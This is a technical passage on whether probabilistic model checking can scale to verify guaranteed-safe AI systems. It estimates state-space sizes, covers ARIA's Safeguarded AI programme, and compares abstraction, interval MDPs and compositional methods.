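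The number of agents matters most. Four kinds of weather multiply the total by 4, while an eleventh agent multiplies it by 800,000.

The agents' choices take up memory too. If each of the nine other agents can speed up, slow down or carry on, and the model assigns no probabilities to these choices, every state has 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations of choices. In mcsta's memory format, with one outcome per combination, each state would take about 630 KB instead of 76 bytes.

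**DNA screening.** The narrowest of the eight examples is an AI that decides which DNA sequences a laboratory may make. Dalrymple and colleagues say that building a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens needs no complex world model. Suppose a regulator has a list of 100,000 forbidden sequences, each 50 bases long. A program that reads an order one base at a time needs to store only how much of a forbidden sequence the latest bases match. That takes at most about 5 million states. In each state, the customer can choose any of four next bases, so the model fits into about 740 MB.

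But the specification in the example is much broader. It requires the AI to reject any sequence that could help someone produce a pathogen or a toxic substance, and the world model has to relate molecular structures to disease. There are about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of 200 bases, and a model that predicts what each one does in a human body would need many more variables.

A guaranteed-safe AI might allocate a data centre's computers to customers and keep unauthorised programs off them. If each of 100 computers is either idle or working for one of ten customers, there are 11¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10¹⁰⁴. If the specification only limits how many computers each customer may use, the model can record only the number of computers each customer is using, which gives about 47 trillion states. If the specification also forbids customers from reading data that a previous customer left behind, the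 model must track each computer separately.

Suppose a household robot and two residents each have 1,000 possible positions, which makes 10⁹ combinations. Fifty movable objects, each in one of 100 places, multiply this by 10¹⁰⁰. Twenty doors, taps and appliances, each with two settings such as open or shut, multiply it by about another million. The model then has about 10¹¹⁵ states.

A specification about physical harm may let the designer leave out most of the objects. Keeping only five dangerous ones, such as knives and hot pans, leaves about 10²⁵ states. But the designer can safely omit a toy only if nobody could trip over it. The robot is also supposed to work in homes with different layouts, so the checker would have to repeat the analysis for each layout or treat the layout as another variable.

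In the medical adviser example, the world model covers the human body and the environmental factors behind disease. If it includes 100 bodily quantities with ten levels each, it has 10¹⁰⁰ states. The adviser can measure only some of these quantities, so the problem is also partially observable, and current tools can handle only very small problems of this kind.

Dalrymple and colleagues' broadest example is an AI that proposes ways to stabilise the climate without harming ecosystems. A model that contains only the average global temperature and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, with 1,000 levels each, has a million states but can't represent a drought in one region.

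A grid of the Earth's surface with squares of one degree of latitude and longitude has 64,800 squares. Thirty layers of air make 1.94 million cells. If each cell has five quantities, such as temperature and humidity, the model contains 9.72 million numbers. With ten possible levels per number, it has 10 to the power of 9.72 million states, even without oceans, ice or living things. A computer can store one of these states in about 5 MB and simulate how it develops, but it cannot go through them all one by one.

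The table compares these estimates with models that researchers have checked. As before, the last column gives the number of yes-or-no variables that would produce as many states.

| Model | Status | States | Variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, two global averages | Estimate | 10⁶ | 20 |
| DNA screening against a list | Estimate | 5 × 10⁶ | 22 |
| File transfer | Checked state by state | 3.6 × 10⁹ | 32 |
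| Contract signing | Checked symbolically | 6.6 × 10¹⁴ | 49 |
| Household robot, 5 objects | Estimate | 10²⁵ | 83 |
| Road scene, 10 agents | Estimate | 10⁵⁹ | 196 |
| Spacecraft design | Checked for deadlocks, no probabilities | 5.9 × 10⁷⁸ | 262 |
| Medical adviser | Estimate | 10¹⁰⁰ | 332 |
| Data centre, 100 computers | Estimate | 10¹⁰⁴ | 346 |
| Household robot, 50 objects | Estimate | 10¹¹⁵ | 382 |
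| Atmosphere on a one-degree grid | Estimate | 10 to the power of 9.72 million | 32 million |

The road scene needs 164 more yes-or-no variables than the file-transfer model, so an explicit engine's memory would have to double 164 times. If computers' memory doubled every two years, closing this gap through hardware alone would take about 330 years.

A symbolic engine might do better on the road scene, since those in Storm and PRISM handled a spacecraft design with more states. But they computed no probabilities for that design, and a safety guarantee for a car would need them. The devices in the design also depended on a few central machines and hardly at all on each other, whereas drivers, cyclists and pedestrians constantly react to one another, so a decision diagram would have to represent many of them together.

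### World models that AI systems learn

All these estimates assume that someone can write down the rules by which the world changes. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) argues that this may be infeasible for robots and vehicles in complex environments, because a probabilistic model checker needs an MDP that specifies every random transition. This problem is separate from state explosion, since a model checker can't generate states from rules that nobody knows. The paper proposes instead learning a model from data, which can generate realistic scenarios without anyone having to write out its transitions.

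A learned model still has states. Dreamer, for example, is a well-known series of AI systems that learn to predict their surroundings and then practise inside those predictions. DreamerV2, from 2020, describes the current situation partly with 32 variables that each have 32 possible values, which allows 32³² = 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸.

DreamerV2 also carries forward a list of continuous numbers that summarises what has happened so far. The version for Atari games has 600 of them. Stored with 32 bits each, they can take about 10⁵⁷⁸⁰ combinations of values. Only a tiny fraction of these combinations would occur in practice, but nobody has a list of them.

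Such a model would be very hard for an explicit engine even without its continuous part. DreamerV3, from 2023, predicts at least a small probability for every value of each of the 32 variables. Any of the 10⁴⁸ combinations can therefore follow any other in a single step, and listing the outcomes for just one state would take 10⁴⁸ entries. The network can describe the same distribution with 32 × 32 = 1,024 probabilities because it predicts the 32 variables independently of each other once the continuous part is known.

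Learned variables are also hard to use in a specification. In the corridor program, `x=4` means that the robot is at the bottom of the stairs. No single variable in Dreamer has to have such a definite meaning, so a designer who wants to forbid falls would first need a reliable way to recognise a fall from the values of all the variables together.

More recent systems are even less like a list of states. Dreamer 4, from 2025, represents video frames with continuous numbers only. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, also from 2025, generates a world that a user can explore, as video at 24 frames per second. Each frame has 1280 × 720 pixels, which take 22 million bits to store without compression. Almost all possible images are meaningless noise, so 22 million far overestimates the number of yes-or-no variables the system needs. But a frame also leaves out part of the state, such as whatever is behind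 the viewer, and Genie 3 has to use earlier frames to keep those things in place.

The number of parameters in a learned model, which developers usually give as its size, is a poor guide to its number of states. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Once training ends, they stay the same whatever happens in the modelled world, so they don't multiply the states. A network with a billion parameters that predicts a single coin flip has two final states, heads and tails, while the short PRISM program for twenty robots in a corridor describes over a trillion states.

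The number of parameters does affect how long a checker takes to build a model. A network with 10 billion parameters typically needs about 20 billion arithmetic operations for one prediction. Making one prediction for each of a billion states would take about five and a half hours on a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second.

If an AI kept learning while in use, its parameters would become part of the state. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a household robot that would learn continuously in this way. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters would add 16 billion yes-or-no variables to the model. The practical alternative is to keep the network fixed between updates and verify it again after each one.

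### A dispute about whether checking is feasible

Dalrymple, known online as davidad, had already addressed the question of size in *A list of core AI safety problems*, a 2023 post on his plans for safe AI. He wrote that nobody will know enough about the world to prove that an unlucky coincidence can't cause a catastrophe, and proposed using probabilistic model checking to get guaranteed bounds on the probability of one instead.

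A commenter replied that he did not believe this was feasible, "even in principle". He argued that a world model would have too many states and actions for a tool like COOL-MC to build a Markov chain from it. He said the tool could stop when it ran out of time, but it would then miss some combinations of states and actions. It could also group states together, but the result would then depend on how good the grouping was.

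Dalrymple agreed with much of this. He expected that verifying real systems would require dividing a continuous range of states into finitely many groups, that AI would learn most of these groupings, and that tighter bounds would take more computing time. But he disagreed that this made guarantees impossible. In his view, a tool can compute a sound bound for a model with infinitely many states in finite time. The bound might be too loose to justify using the AI, in which case the AI would never leave its secure environment and the project would fail without causing a disaster.

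The corridor shows how a bound can be sound but useless. Suppose the tool runs out of time after examining only the first square. It can still give a sound upper bound on the robot's risk of falling by counting the unexplored second square as a fall. The robot falls from the first square with probability 0.05 and reaches the second with probability 0.95, so the bound is 1. This is correct, since the true maximum is 0.24, but it can't be used to verify that the risk stays within any limit below 1.

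So Dalrymple is right that an incomplete search doesn't have to produce a false guarantee. But the examples he and the commenter discussed don't show whether the guarantee would be tight enough to be useful. Bacci and Parker's method needed about 75,000 groups for seven steps of the pole on a cart, which has only four continuous variables. Ten road users, each described by two coordinates, a heading and a speed, have 40 variables in total, and dividing each variable into just ten ranges would produce 10⁴⁰ groups.

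Dalrymple wrote that he doesn't expect existing model-checking methods "to scale well", and that powerful AI would have to help search for proof certificates, which could combine several kinds of argument instead of relying on one grouping of all the states. He said this depends on a good framework for building world models out of parts, which he considered the hardest piece of the plan and the one to work on first.

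In another exchange under the same post, Dalrymple gave a second reason for leaving human behaviour open. Asked how his plan would prevent an AI from manipulating people on a large scale, he answered that the world model should make few assumptions about how people behave, because an AI could use a detailed model of how human brains respond to language to find effective propaganda. A smaller model of people could therefore be safer as well as easier to verify. But it would make some guarantees harder to obtain. A medical adviser works by influencing what patients do, and a model that leaves their response open can't be used to show that good advice will improve their health.

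In the same discussion, Dalrymple described the final proof as being about a small policy network combined with a model of "an Earth-like situation", which would be the most ambitious world model. A model that recorded only whether each of 8 billion people was alive would have 8 billion yes-or-no variables. If the specification only set a minimum number of survivors, the model could record that number instead, which has about 8 billion possible values, only slightly more than twice the size of the file-transfer model. But to predict how the number would change, the model would also have to include whatever might kill people, and this would account for nearly all of its states.

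### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the best-funded attempt Dalrymple has led to put these ideas into practice. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build support for allowing powerful AI to act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

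Dalrymple has since cancelled a planned project to train specialised AI for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that general-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected, and that he thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for machine learning into software tools for modelling and verification.

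According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes. The first-round projects will run to completion. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects. Nora Ammann has taken over as its director, and Dalrymple is a technical adviser.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and a lower chance of international agreement on gatekeepers, so they are not evidence that state explosion made the original plan unworkable. Because of the changes, the programme will test fewer of the large world models than ARIA first intended.

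World models for cybersecurity need to cover much less of the world. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of translating a program into a safer language, the world model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can and can't do.

The programs themselves can have an enormous number of states, since one megabyte of memory can hold about 10 to the power of 2.5 million different contents. Engineers have still proved important properties of real software, because they can reason about what a program's instructions do to any memory contents. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann cites seL4, the core of an operating system, as an example. It was among the formally verified components that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

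This success shows that verification is sometimes possible even when a system has a huge number of states. The same approach may not work for a road or a household, where the guarantee would have to be a probability and the rules are far less certain than those of a computer. Ammann also notes that the effort of writing such proofs has scaled poorly with the size of the system. The programme is betting that AI can take over most of this work.

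Its longer-term ambitions still include large world models. Ammann lists electricity grids, robots among people, epidemics, and climate and weather prediction as possible applications. She wants a common modelling language that can describe systems with infinitely many states or variables. She writes that physical systems with neural controllers have state spaces "too large" for techniques designed around discrete, hand-written programs, and sees certificates learned by neural networks as an alternative. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists active theory projects at the University of Birmingham on such certificates, at Oxford on certifying AI agents, and at York on modelling and verifying systems with random behaviour.

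The thesis gives no number of states for any system the programme has verified or hopes to verify. It measures scale by how close a verified product is to practical use, from toy examples to complete systems that keep working after changes and attacks.

One of the physical applications, a project on pharmaceutical supply chains, suggests how large the models could become. ARIA doesn't report the sizes of the mathematical models the project's researchers built, but a network of 20 warehouses that each stock 50 medicines would have 1,000 stock levels to track. With ten possible values for each level, the model would have 10¹⁰⁰⁰ states. The blood-platelet model that COOL-MC checked has 1.68 million states and covers a single product at a single blood bank.

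## Abstraction: how far merging states shrinks a model

Modelers often shrink their models by hand. The Bluetooth model skips clock ticks in which nothing random can happen, which leaves the answers unchanged. The blood-platelet model counts platelets in units of four pools, which may change its answers. Abstraction shrinks a model systematically, so that bounds verified on the smaller model also hold for the original. An exact abstraction gives the same probabilities as the original, and an approximate one gives a range that contains them.

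### Merging states that behave alike

The standard exact method is bisimulation. Two states of a Markov chain are bisimilar if the specification treats them alike and if, for every group of bisimilar states, both have the same total probability of moving into that group. In an MDP, every choice in one state also needs a matching choice in the other. Merging bisimilar states doesn't change the probability of any property that the usual specification languages can express.

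Suppose a factory has N identical machines, each either working or broken. In every time step, a working machine breaks with probability 0.01, and a repair crew fixes a broken one with probability 0.1. The question is how likely it is that all the machines will be broken at once within 1,000 steps. The model has 2ᴺ states. With two machines, a tool can find the bisimilar states as follows:

1. It starts with two groups. One contains the state in which both machines are broken, and the other contains the remaining three states.
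2. It calculates how likely each of these three is to lead to "both broken" in the next step. If both machines work, the probability is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If only one works, it is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, whichever machine it is.
3. It puts the state in which both machines work into a group of its own and checks again. The other two states still agree on everything, so it merges them.

That leaves three states instead of four. With N machines, only the number of broken ones matters, so N + 1 states remain. The model for 20 machines shrinks from 1,048,576 states to 21, and the model for 300 machines shrinks from 2 × 10⁹⁰ to 301.

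Now suppose the second machine is older and breaks with probability 0.02. If only the first machine works, the probability that both are broken in the next step is still 0.009, but if only the second works, it is 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. The tool has to keep all four states. With more machines, the saving depends on how many of them are alike:

| Twenty machines | States after merging |
|---|---|
| All identical | 21 |
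| Two types, ten of each | 121 |
| Four types, five of each | 1,296 |
| Ten types, two of each | 59,049 |
| All different | 1,048,576 |

Merging states that differ only in the order of identical components shrinks a model little if each component has many states of its own. It divides the number of states by at most N!, the number of ways to order N components. For the ten agents in the road scene, 10! is about 3.6 million, so merging would reduce 10⁵⁹ states to about 3 × 10⁵² at best. Even that would require every car, cyclist and pedestrian to behave by the same rules.

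Exact merging is even harder when probabilities are estimated from data. If engineers measured twenty identical machines separately, they would get twenty slightly different failure rates. *Approximate Bisimulation Minimisation* (2021) points out that bisimulation can then miss the symmetry entirely, and that the efficient algorithms for exact merging don't work for states that are only nearly alike.

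A tool also has to find the states before it can merge them. Nobody could list 2³⁰⁰ states, so the modeller would have to notice the symmetry and write a program that tracks only the number of broken machines. Another option is to merge states while they are still in a decision diagram. Hensel and colleagues report that the merged model is then often small enough for Storm to store explicitly. But merging this way also takes memory, and the reliability analysis of the European Space Agency's satellite failed at this step.

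### How much exact methods save in practice

Merging states shrinks standard test models only modestly. *Splitter Orderings for Probabilistic Bisimulation* (2023) compares total running times with and without merging. Merging cut the time to less than 30% of the original on a file-transfer protocol, to about half on a protocol that lets a network recover from faults, and to 70% on a protocol for choosing a leader among connected devices. On one group of models, merging reduced the size to about 40% of the original, the equivalent of removing 1.3 yes-or-no variables, but took as much time as it saved. On another group, it made the whole analysis slower.

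Other exact methods remove states that bisimulation keeps apart. *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (Matsumoto, Watanabe and Waga, 2026) uses the fact that a specification often doesn't depend on what happens along the way. Suppose the robot in the corridor always strides. Its chance of eventually falling is 0.145 from the first square and 0.1 from the second, so the two squares are not bisimilar. But if the only question is whether the robot ever falls, a tool can delete the second square and connect the first directly to the outcomes, with probability 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 for the exit and 0.145 for the stairs.

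Matsumoto and colleagues tested this on Markov chains from QComp. The table shows the result for the first specification they tried on each of five models.

| Model | States before | States after | Change in transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable circuit from unreliable parts | 18,826,082 | 7,879,952 | −10,957,110 |
| Anonymous web browsing | 359,622 | 272,262 | +780,640 |
| Contract signing | 115,710 | 114,687 | −1,023 |
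| File transfer | 5,192 | 3,469 | −1,467 |
| Leader election | 4,244 | 4,227 | +126,835 |

On the circuit model, shortcutting reduced the total time from 1,065 seconds to 494, whereas bisimulation alone reduced it only to 1,058. But on the leader election model, removing 17 states multiplied the number of transitions by about 25, because deleting a state with many ways in and many ways out means adding a transition for every combination. The largest speed-up that Matsumoto and colleagues report, 18-fold, was on contract signing, but the procedure was just as fast with shortcutting switched off. Most of the gain came from the way the tool prepares the model for Storm.

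The tool reads a complete list of states, so it can only shorten the calculation on models that already fit on the computer. *Out of Control* (2020) avoids this with a method that simplifies the program before expanding it into states. The method removes steps from the program's control flow, much as shortcutting removes states. It saved more than bisimulation on the circuit model, but much less on a model of a pole. It works poorly when many variables depend on each other.

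### Merging states that differ

Larger savings require merging states that behave differently, and the smaller model then has to allow for the differences. Dalrymple and colleagues define when such an abstraction is sound by comparing two ways to take a step. The first is to run the real system for one step and then find the abstract state the result belongs to. The second is to find the abstract state of the starting point and then run the abstract model for one step. The abstraction is sound if the second way allows everything that can happen in the first.

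The merged model may allow much more than the original. Suppose a tool merges the two squares of the corridor into one state, "in the corridor". This state has all the choices of both squares. The robot can stride or creep, as on the second square, or make the first square's move, which has a 0.05 probability of a fall and otherwise leaves it in the corridor. The robot can therefore repeat the first square's move until it falls, so the upper bound on the risk is 1, which is sound but useless.

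Kwiatkowska and Parker's *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking* explains how to measure this looseness by turning the merged model into a game. One player decides which of the merged squares the robot is really on, and the other makes the robot's choices. If both try to make the robot fall, the result is the upper bound of 1. If the first player tries to prevent the fall and the second tries to cause it, the result is a lower bound on the true maximum. In that case, the first player always picks the second square, the robot creeps, and the lower bound is 0.2.

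So the merged model shows that the maximum risk lies between 0.2 and 1. If the specification allowed a risk of at most 0.15, the tool could already reject the robot. If the limit were 0.25, the tool could not decide, because 0.25 falls between the bounds, and it would have to split the merged state and recompute them. Abstraction refinement automates this. It starts with a few large groups of states, computes both bounds, and keeps splitting groups and recomputing until the bounds are close enough. In the corridor, the first split restores the original model.

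On larger models, the loop can stop much earlier. In one of Kwiatkowska and Parker's examples, where people chose which states to merge, an abstraction with 627 states replaced a network protocol model with 1,048,575, equivalent to removing almost 11 yes-or-no variables. In another, the upper and lower bounds coincided, and the abstraction covered versions of a protocol that were too large to check directly. How well merging works depends on whether a few groups of states capture what matters to the specification. If they don't, the loop keeps splitting groups until the abstraction is itself too large.

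### Interval MDPs

Dalrymple pointed to interval MDPs when he argued that a tool can compute sound bounds for a model with infinitely many states. An interval MDP gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single number. To find the worst case, the checker assumes that an opponent picks probabilities within these ranges and can change them at every step.

Using ranges of probabilities recovers some of the reduction in states that is lost when machines differ slightly. Suppose the twenty machines have failure probabilities between 0.0098 and 0.0103. An interval model can again count only the broken machines, so it needs just 21 states. But while the highest failure probability is only about 5% above the lowest, the highest possible probability that all twenty break in the same step is 2.7 times the lowest.

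Researchers mostly use interval MDPs for continuous systems, where a tool divides the possible positions and speeds into cells. For example, the robot might travel ten steps along an open edge, with a risk of falling in each step that rises from 2% beside the wall to 12% at the edge. If one cell covers the full width, the tool can prove only that the total risk is between 18% and 72%. With ten narrow strips, a robot that stays in the strip beside the wall has a risk of between 2% and 3% per step, so its total risk is between 18% and 26%.

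Narrow cells are cheap in one dimension, but a grid with k cells per dimension has kᵈ cells in d dimensions. Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, used 30 cells per dimension for a robot with two coordinates and two speeds, which makes 30⁴ = 810,000 cells. Their compact format took 3.4 GB, or about 4.2 KB per cell. At the same rate, other dimensions would need:

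| Dimensions | Cells | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 3.8 MB |
| 4 | 810,000 | 3.4 GB |
| 6 | 729 million | 3.1 TB |
| 8 | 656 billion | 2.7 PB |
| 10 | 590 trillion | 2.5 exabytes |

The format is compact because it treats the random disturbances to each variable as independent. An ordinary interval MDP stores a probability range for every pair of cells and every action. For the robot, this took 80 GB even after leaving out impossible moves. The compact version stores separate ranges for each variable's moves. With d variables divided into k intervals each, this reduces the number of ranges by a factor of kᵈ⁻¹/d, or 6,750 for the robot, counting impossible moves in both versions. But it still has to keep all 810,000 cells, because the robot can be in any of them.

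### How tight the bounds are

*Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) compares several kinds of abstraction on problems with two to four dimensions. The table gives the lower and upper bounds on the probability of success, averaged over 100 randomly chosen starting cells. For the vehicles, success means reaching a goal without entering a forbidden area.

| System | Dimensions | Cells | Interval MDP | Set-valued MDP |
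|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple vehicle, coarse grid | 2 | 901 | 0.645 to 1.000 | 0.923 to 1.000 |
| Simple vehicle, fine grid | 2 | 5,626 | 0.957 to 1.000 | 0.984 to 1.000 |
| Vehicle with friction, coarse noise | 3 | 27,001 | 0.048 to 0.976 | 0.411 to 0.969 |
| Vehicle with friction, fine noise | 3 | 27,001 | 0.479 to 0.972 | 0.707 to 0.963 |
| Temperature in four rooms | 4 | 20,737 | 0.857 to 1.000 | 0.975 to 1.000 |

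In the third row, the interval MDP guarantees a success rate of only 4.8%, although the same controller succeeded in 86.6% of simulations. This is partly because an interval MDP gives each cell its own probability range. Suppose a gust of wind has a probability of 0.2 and pushes the vehicle into either cell 5 or cell 6, but the tool can't determine which. It records a range from 0 to 0.2 for each cell, which can permit a probability of 0 for both, as if the gust never blew. If those two cells lead to the goal, the opponent will choose 0 for both.

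The set-valued MDPs that Gracia and Lahijanian propose avoid this mistake by assigning the probability of 0.2 to the pair of cells and letting the opponent choose only between the two. Their bounds are provably at least as tight on the same grid, and they can be much tighter, as the table shows. Dividing the possible disturbances into 101 pieces instead of 37 ("fine noise" in the table) also helped a lot.

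So the tightness of the bounds depends on more than the number of dimensions. Still, the largest problem in both papers has four dimensions, as does the pole on a cart that Bacci and Parker verified for seven steps. Systems with more dimensions may be verifiable, particularly if their equations are known and their variables hardly affect each other. But a scene with ten road users has 40 dimensions. Even the best bound for the four rooms allows a failure rate of 2.5%, and a regulator who wanted a limit of one in a million would need far finer cells.

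### Errors that accumulate

A sound abstraction may overstate the risk in the original model but never understates it. A world model that is merely close to reality can understate the real risk. Dalrymple and colleagues' formula (1 − ε)ⁿ applies to this second case, where n is the number of steps and ε is the largest probability that the world model is wrong in any one of them.

Suppose the AI has to act for a million steps, about 28 hours at ten steps per second, and the designer wants model errors to add at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk. The error per step, ε, must then satisfy (1 − ε)^(10⁶) ≥ 0.999. For errors this small, the total is almost exactly a million times ε, so ε can be at most about 0.001 / 1,000,000 = 10⁻⁹.

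This makes it risky to merge states that are only almost alike. If merging changes a machine's probability of breaking from 0.0103 to 0.0098, the model can be off by up to 0.0005 per step, half a million times the tolerable error. An interval MDP would remain sound because its range would include both values, but the resulting bounds would be looser.

A per-step error of 10⁻⁹ is also hard to confirm by observation. To show with 95% confidence that the error is no larger, a tester would have to observe about 3 billion independent steps without a mistake, which would take nine and a half years at ten steps per second.

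### People as nondeterminism

Dalrymple and colleagues propose modelling people by nondeterminism, which is also an abstraction. It merges all states that differ only in what a person is thinking and lets an opponent choose what the person does.

If a model gave each of ten road users 100 possible combinations of goals and moods, these would multiply its states by 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰. Leaving them out shrinks the model as much as removing about 66 yes-or-no variables. The road-scene estimate already leaves them out, since its agents have only a position, a heading and a speed.

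If a model leaves behaviour open instead of assigning it probabilities, unlikely behaviour becomes certain in the worst case. Suppose a self-driving car passes 100 pedestrians. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stepping into the road without looking, and the car fails to stop in one out of ten such cases. The risk of hitting someone is about 0.1%. If the model leaves the pedestrians' behaviour open, all 100 step out in the worst case, and the risk is 99.997%. The worst case can also include coordination between people who have never met, such as one driver blocking the lane that the car needs in order to avoid another.

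A range of probabilities is a compromise that needs no states for people's thoughts. If each pedestrian steps out with a probability between 0 and 1 in 1,000, the upper bound on the risk is about 1%. But someone has to justify the 1 in 1,000 for every situation the model covers, including those in which the AI has changed people's behaviour.

### Abstractions learned from data

To work out the ranges of an interval MDP from equations, a tool needs an accurate model of the system, as *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes. If nobody has one, the ranges can come from data. Nazeri and colleagues build them like this:

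1. They divide the space into cells and record where the system goes from many starting points in each cell, for each action.
2. They draw a box around each landing point, large enough to contain the place where the system would have landed from any other point in the same cell under the same disturbance. To know how large the box must be, they need a limit, fixed in advance, on how strongly a change in the starting point can affect the outcome.
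3. For each variable, they count how many boxes lie entirely inside a given strip of the grid and how many touch it. The first count gives a lower bound on the probability of landing there, and the second gives an upper bound.
4. They widen every range to allow for chance in the sample, so that all the ranges are correct at the same time with a probability of at least 95%.

They prove that the result is then a sound abstraction with at least that probability. This guarantee holds only if the disturbances to different variables are independent and the limit in step 2 is correct.

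For the four-dimensional robot, the guaranteed probability of reaching the goal rose from 50% with 1,000 samples for each cell and action to 79% with 5,000 and 87% with 25,000. With nine actions per cell, the 87% guarantee required about 182 billion samples. A simulator supplied them, and building the abstraction took 2.3 hours on a laptop. A physical robot making one move per second would need almost 6,000 years to collect that many. Nazeri and colleagues' earlier method, which used an ordinary interval MDP, ran out of memory on this problem.

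The method has particular difficulty with rare events. If the robot never enters a certain cell in 25,000 tries, whether entering it is impossible or merely unlikely can't be determined from the data, and the method's formula still gives an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on the probability. If that cell is the staircase, the opponent can use this probability at every step, so the bound on the risk reaches 62% after 1,000 steps. If the rule is that the robot must never fall, with no time limit, the guaranteed probability of success is 0 however much data there is.

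Stronger assumptions can solve this. For systems described by linear equations, *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states a theorem that enough samples can sort all transitions into those with a probability of exactly zero and those whose probability range excludes zero. Roads and households are not linear systems, so a designer modelling them would need another way to prove an event impossible, such as an argument from the laws of physics.

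The number of samples the proof needs per cell and action grows with the logarithm of the number of ranges, so it only about doubles from four dimensions to ten. But the number of cells grows from 810,000 to 590 trillion, and each one needs its own samples. With nine actions and ranges accurate to within 0.01, the ten-dimensional grid would take about 10²¹ samples. Even in four dimensions, proving that an event never seen in the samples has a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ would take 24 billion samples for each cell and action, or about 250 years at the speed of Nazeri and colleagues' laptop.

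An AI might find better groups of states than a regular grid, and Dalrymple expects AI to learn most of them. A poor grouping would only loosen the bounds, as long as a checker confirms for every action in every group that the ranges cover everything the system can do. More groups require more checks, even when an AI chooses the groups. A learned grouping therefore helps only if a few million groups can describe the situation closely enough, or if one proof can cover many groups at once.

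## Compositional verification: checking the parts instead of the whole

Compositional verification derives a guarantee for a whole system from guarantees for its parts. How much work this saves depends on whether the parts run one after another, so that their state counts add, or at the same time, so that they multiply. A model of twenty robots with four states each has about 80 states if the robots run one after another, but 1.1 trillion if they all run at once.

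### Parts that run one after another

Suppose a robot has to cross a million identical rooms in a row. A model of one room has 1,000 states, so the whole model has a billion and takes 76 GB at 76 bytes per state. But if each room has one way in and one way out, the checker only has to solve one room, which takes 76 KB. If the best policy gets the robot through a room with probability 0.999999, the best probability of crossing the whole row is 0.999999 to the power of a million, or about 0.37.

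A model that splits into sub-models like this is a hierarchical MDP. *Abstraction-Refinement for Hierarchical Probabilistic Models* (Junges and Spaan, 2022) replaces each sub-model with a single state of a much smaller MDP. Analysing the sub-model gives the probabilities of leaving that state. This works only if the best choices within each sub-model are also the best for the whole model. That holds, for example, when a sub-model has only one exit or contains no choices.

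The sub-models are often similar but not identical, like rooms whose floors differ in slipperiness. Junges and Spaan's tool can analyse a group of them at once by treating the slipperiness as a range. In their small example of sending messages over a channel of varying quality, using one range for all the qualities gives an expected total time between 7.68 and 18.75. Splitting the qualities into two groups narrows this to between 10.12 and 14.25. The true value is about 12.3.

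Their largest model has about a billion states in 236,802 sub-models. On a laptop with memory limited to 8 GB, analysing every sub-model took 738 seconds. Using ranges brought the lower bound to 90% of the upper bound in 43 seconds, and to 95% in 130 seconds. On some network models, using ranges was slower than analysing the sub-models one by one.

A robot's best policy in a room with two doors depends on what lies behind them. *Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching* (Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two policies that reach the doors with different probabilities. The last two columns of the table show the robot's total chance of success in two different buildings. In the first building, its chance of success is 0.8 after going through door 1 and 0.3 after door 2. In the second, these chances are 0.2 and 0.7.

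| Policy | Reaches door 1 | Reaches door 2 | Success in first building | Success in second building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

So the checker must either solve a room once for each way the building uses it, or find and keep every policy that could be best in some building.

### String diagrams

Researchers in Japan and the Netherlands have developed a general method for joining such parts. They draw each part as a box with entrances and exits, and connect the boxes with wires. These drawings, called string diagrams, come from category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures combine. *Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues, 2023) proves that every way of joining two boxes has a matching way of joining their solutions. A box's solution has to contain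 more than the final answer. To find the expected time to cross two rooms, for example, the solution for the first room must also include the probability of leaving by each exit.

Their largest models have about a billion states and describe a patrol through rooms, floors, buildings and a neighbourhood. Checking them took 22 to 30 seconds. Most of the speed came from solving identical parts once and reusing the result. When the researchers made some identical parts look different, so that the tool had twice as many parts to solve, the time doubled.

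Dividing a model too finely can also slow the tool down. PRISM took about a minute on a model of a system that sends 50 batches of packets. The new tool took one to three seconds when it treated each batch as one part, but did not finish within 20 minutes when it also divided the batches into smaller parts.

The exact method keeps many policies for each part. *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (2024) introduces an approximate version that keeps only sound upper and lower bounds on what the policies can achieve. The first result in the table is from the 2023 experiments, for a patrol model small enough to try in PRISM. The next two are from the approximate method.

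| Model | States | Checked whole | Checked in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood patrol | 100 million | Unfinished after 1,200 s | 22 s |
| 250 × 250 large rooms, one-way doors | 660 million | Out of memory | 58 to 141 s |
| 100 × 100 small rooms, two-way doors | 850,000 | 19 s | Unfinished after 900 s |

With one-way doors, the tool could solve a model of 62,500 rooms by analysing 14 kinds of room. With two-way doors, it failed on a model that an ordinary checker solved in 19 seconds. Two-way doors give each room up to four exits, and the method has difficulty with more than three.

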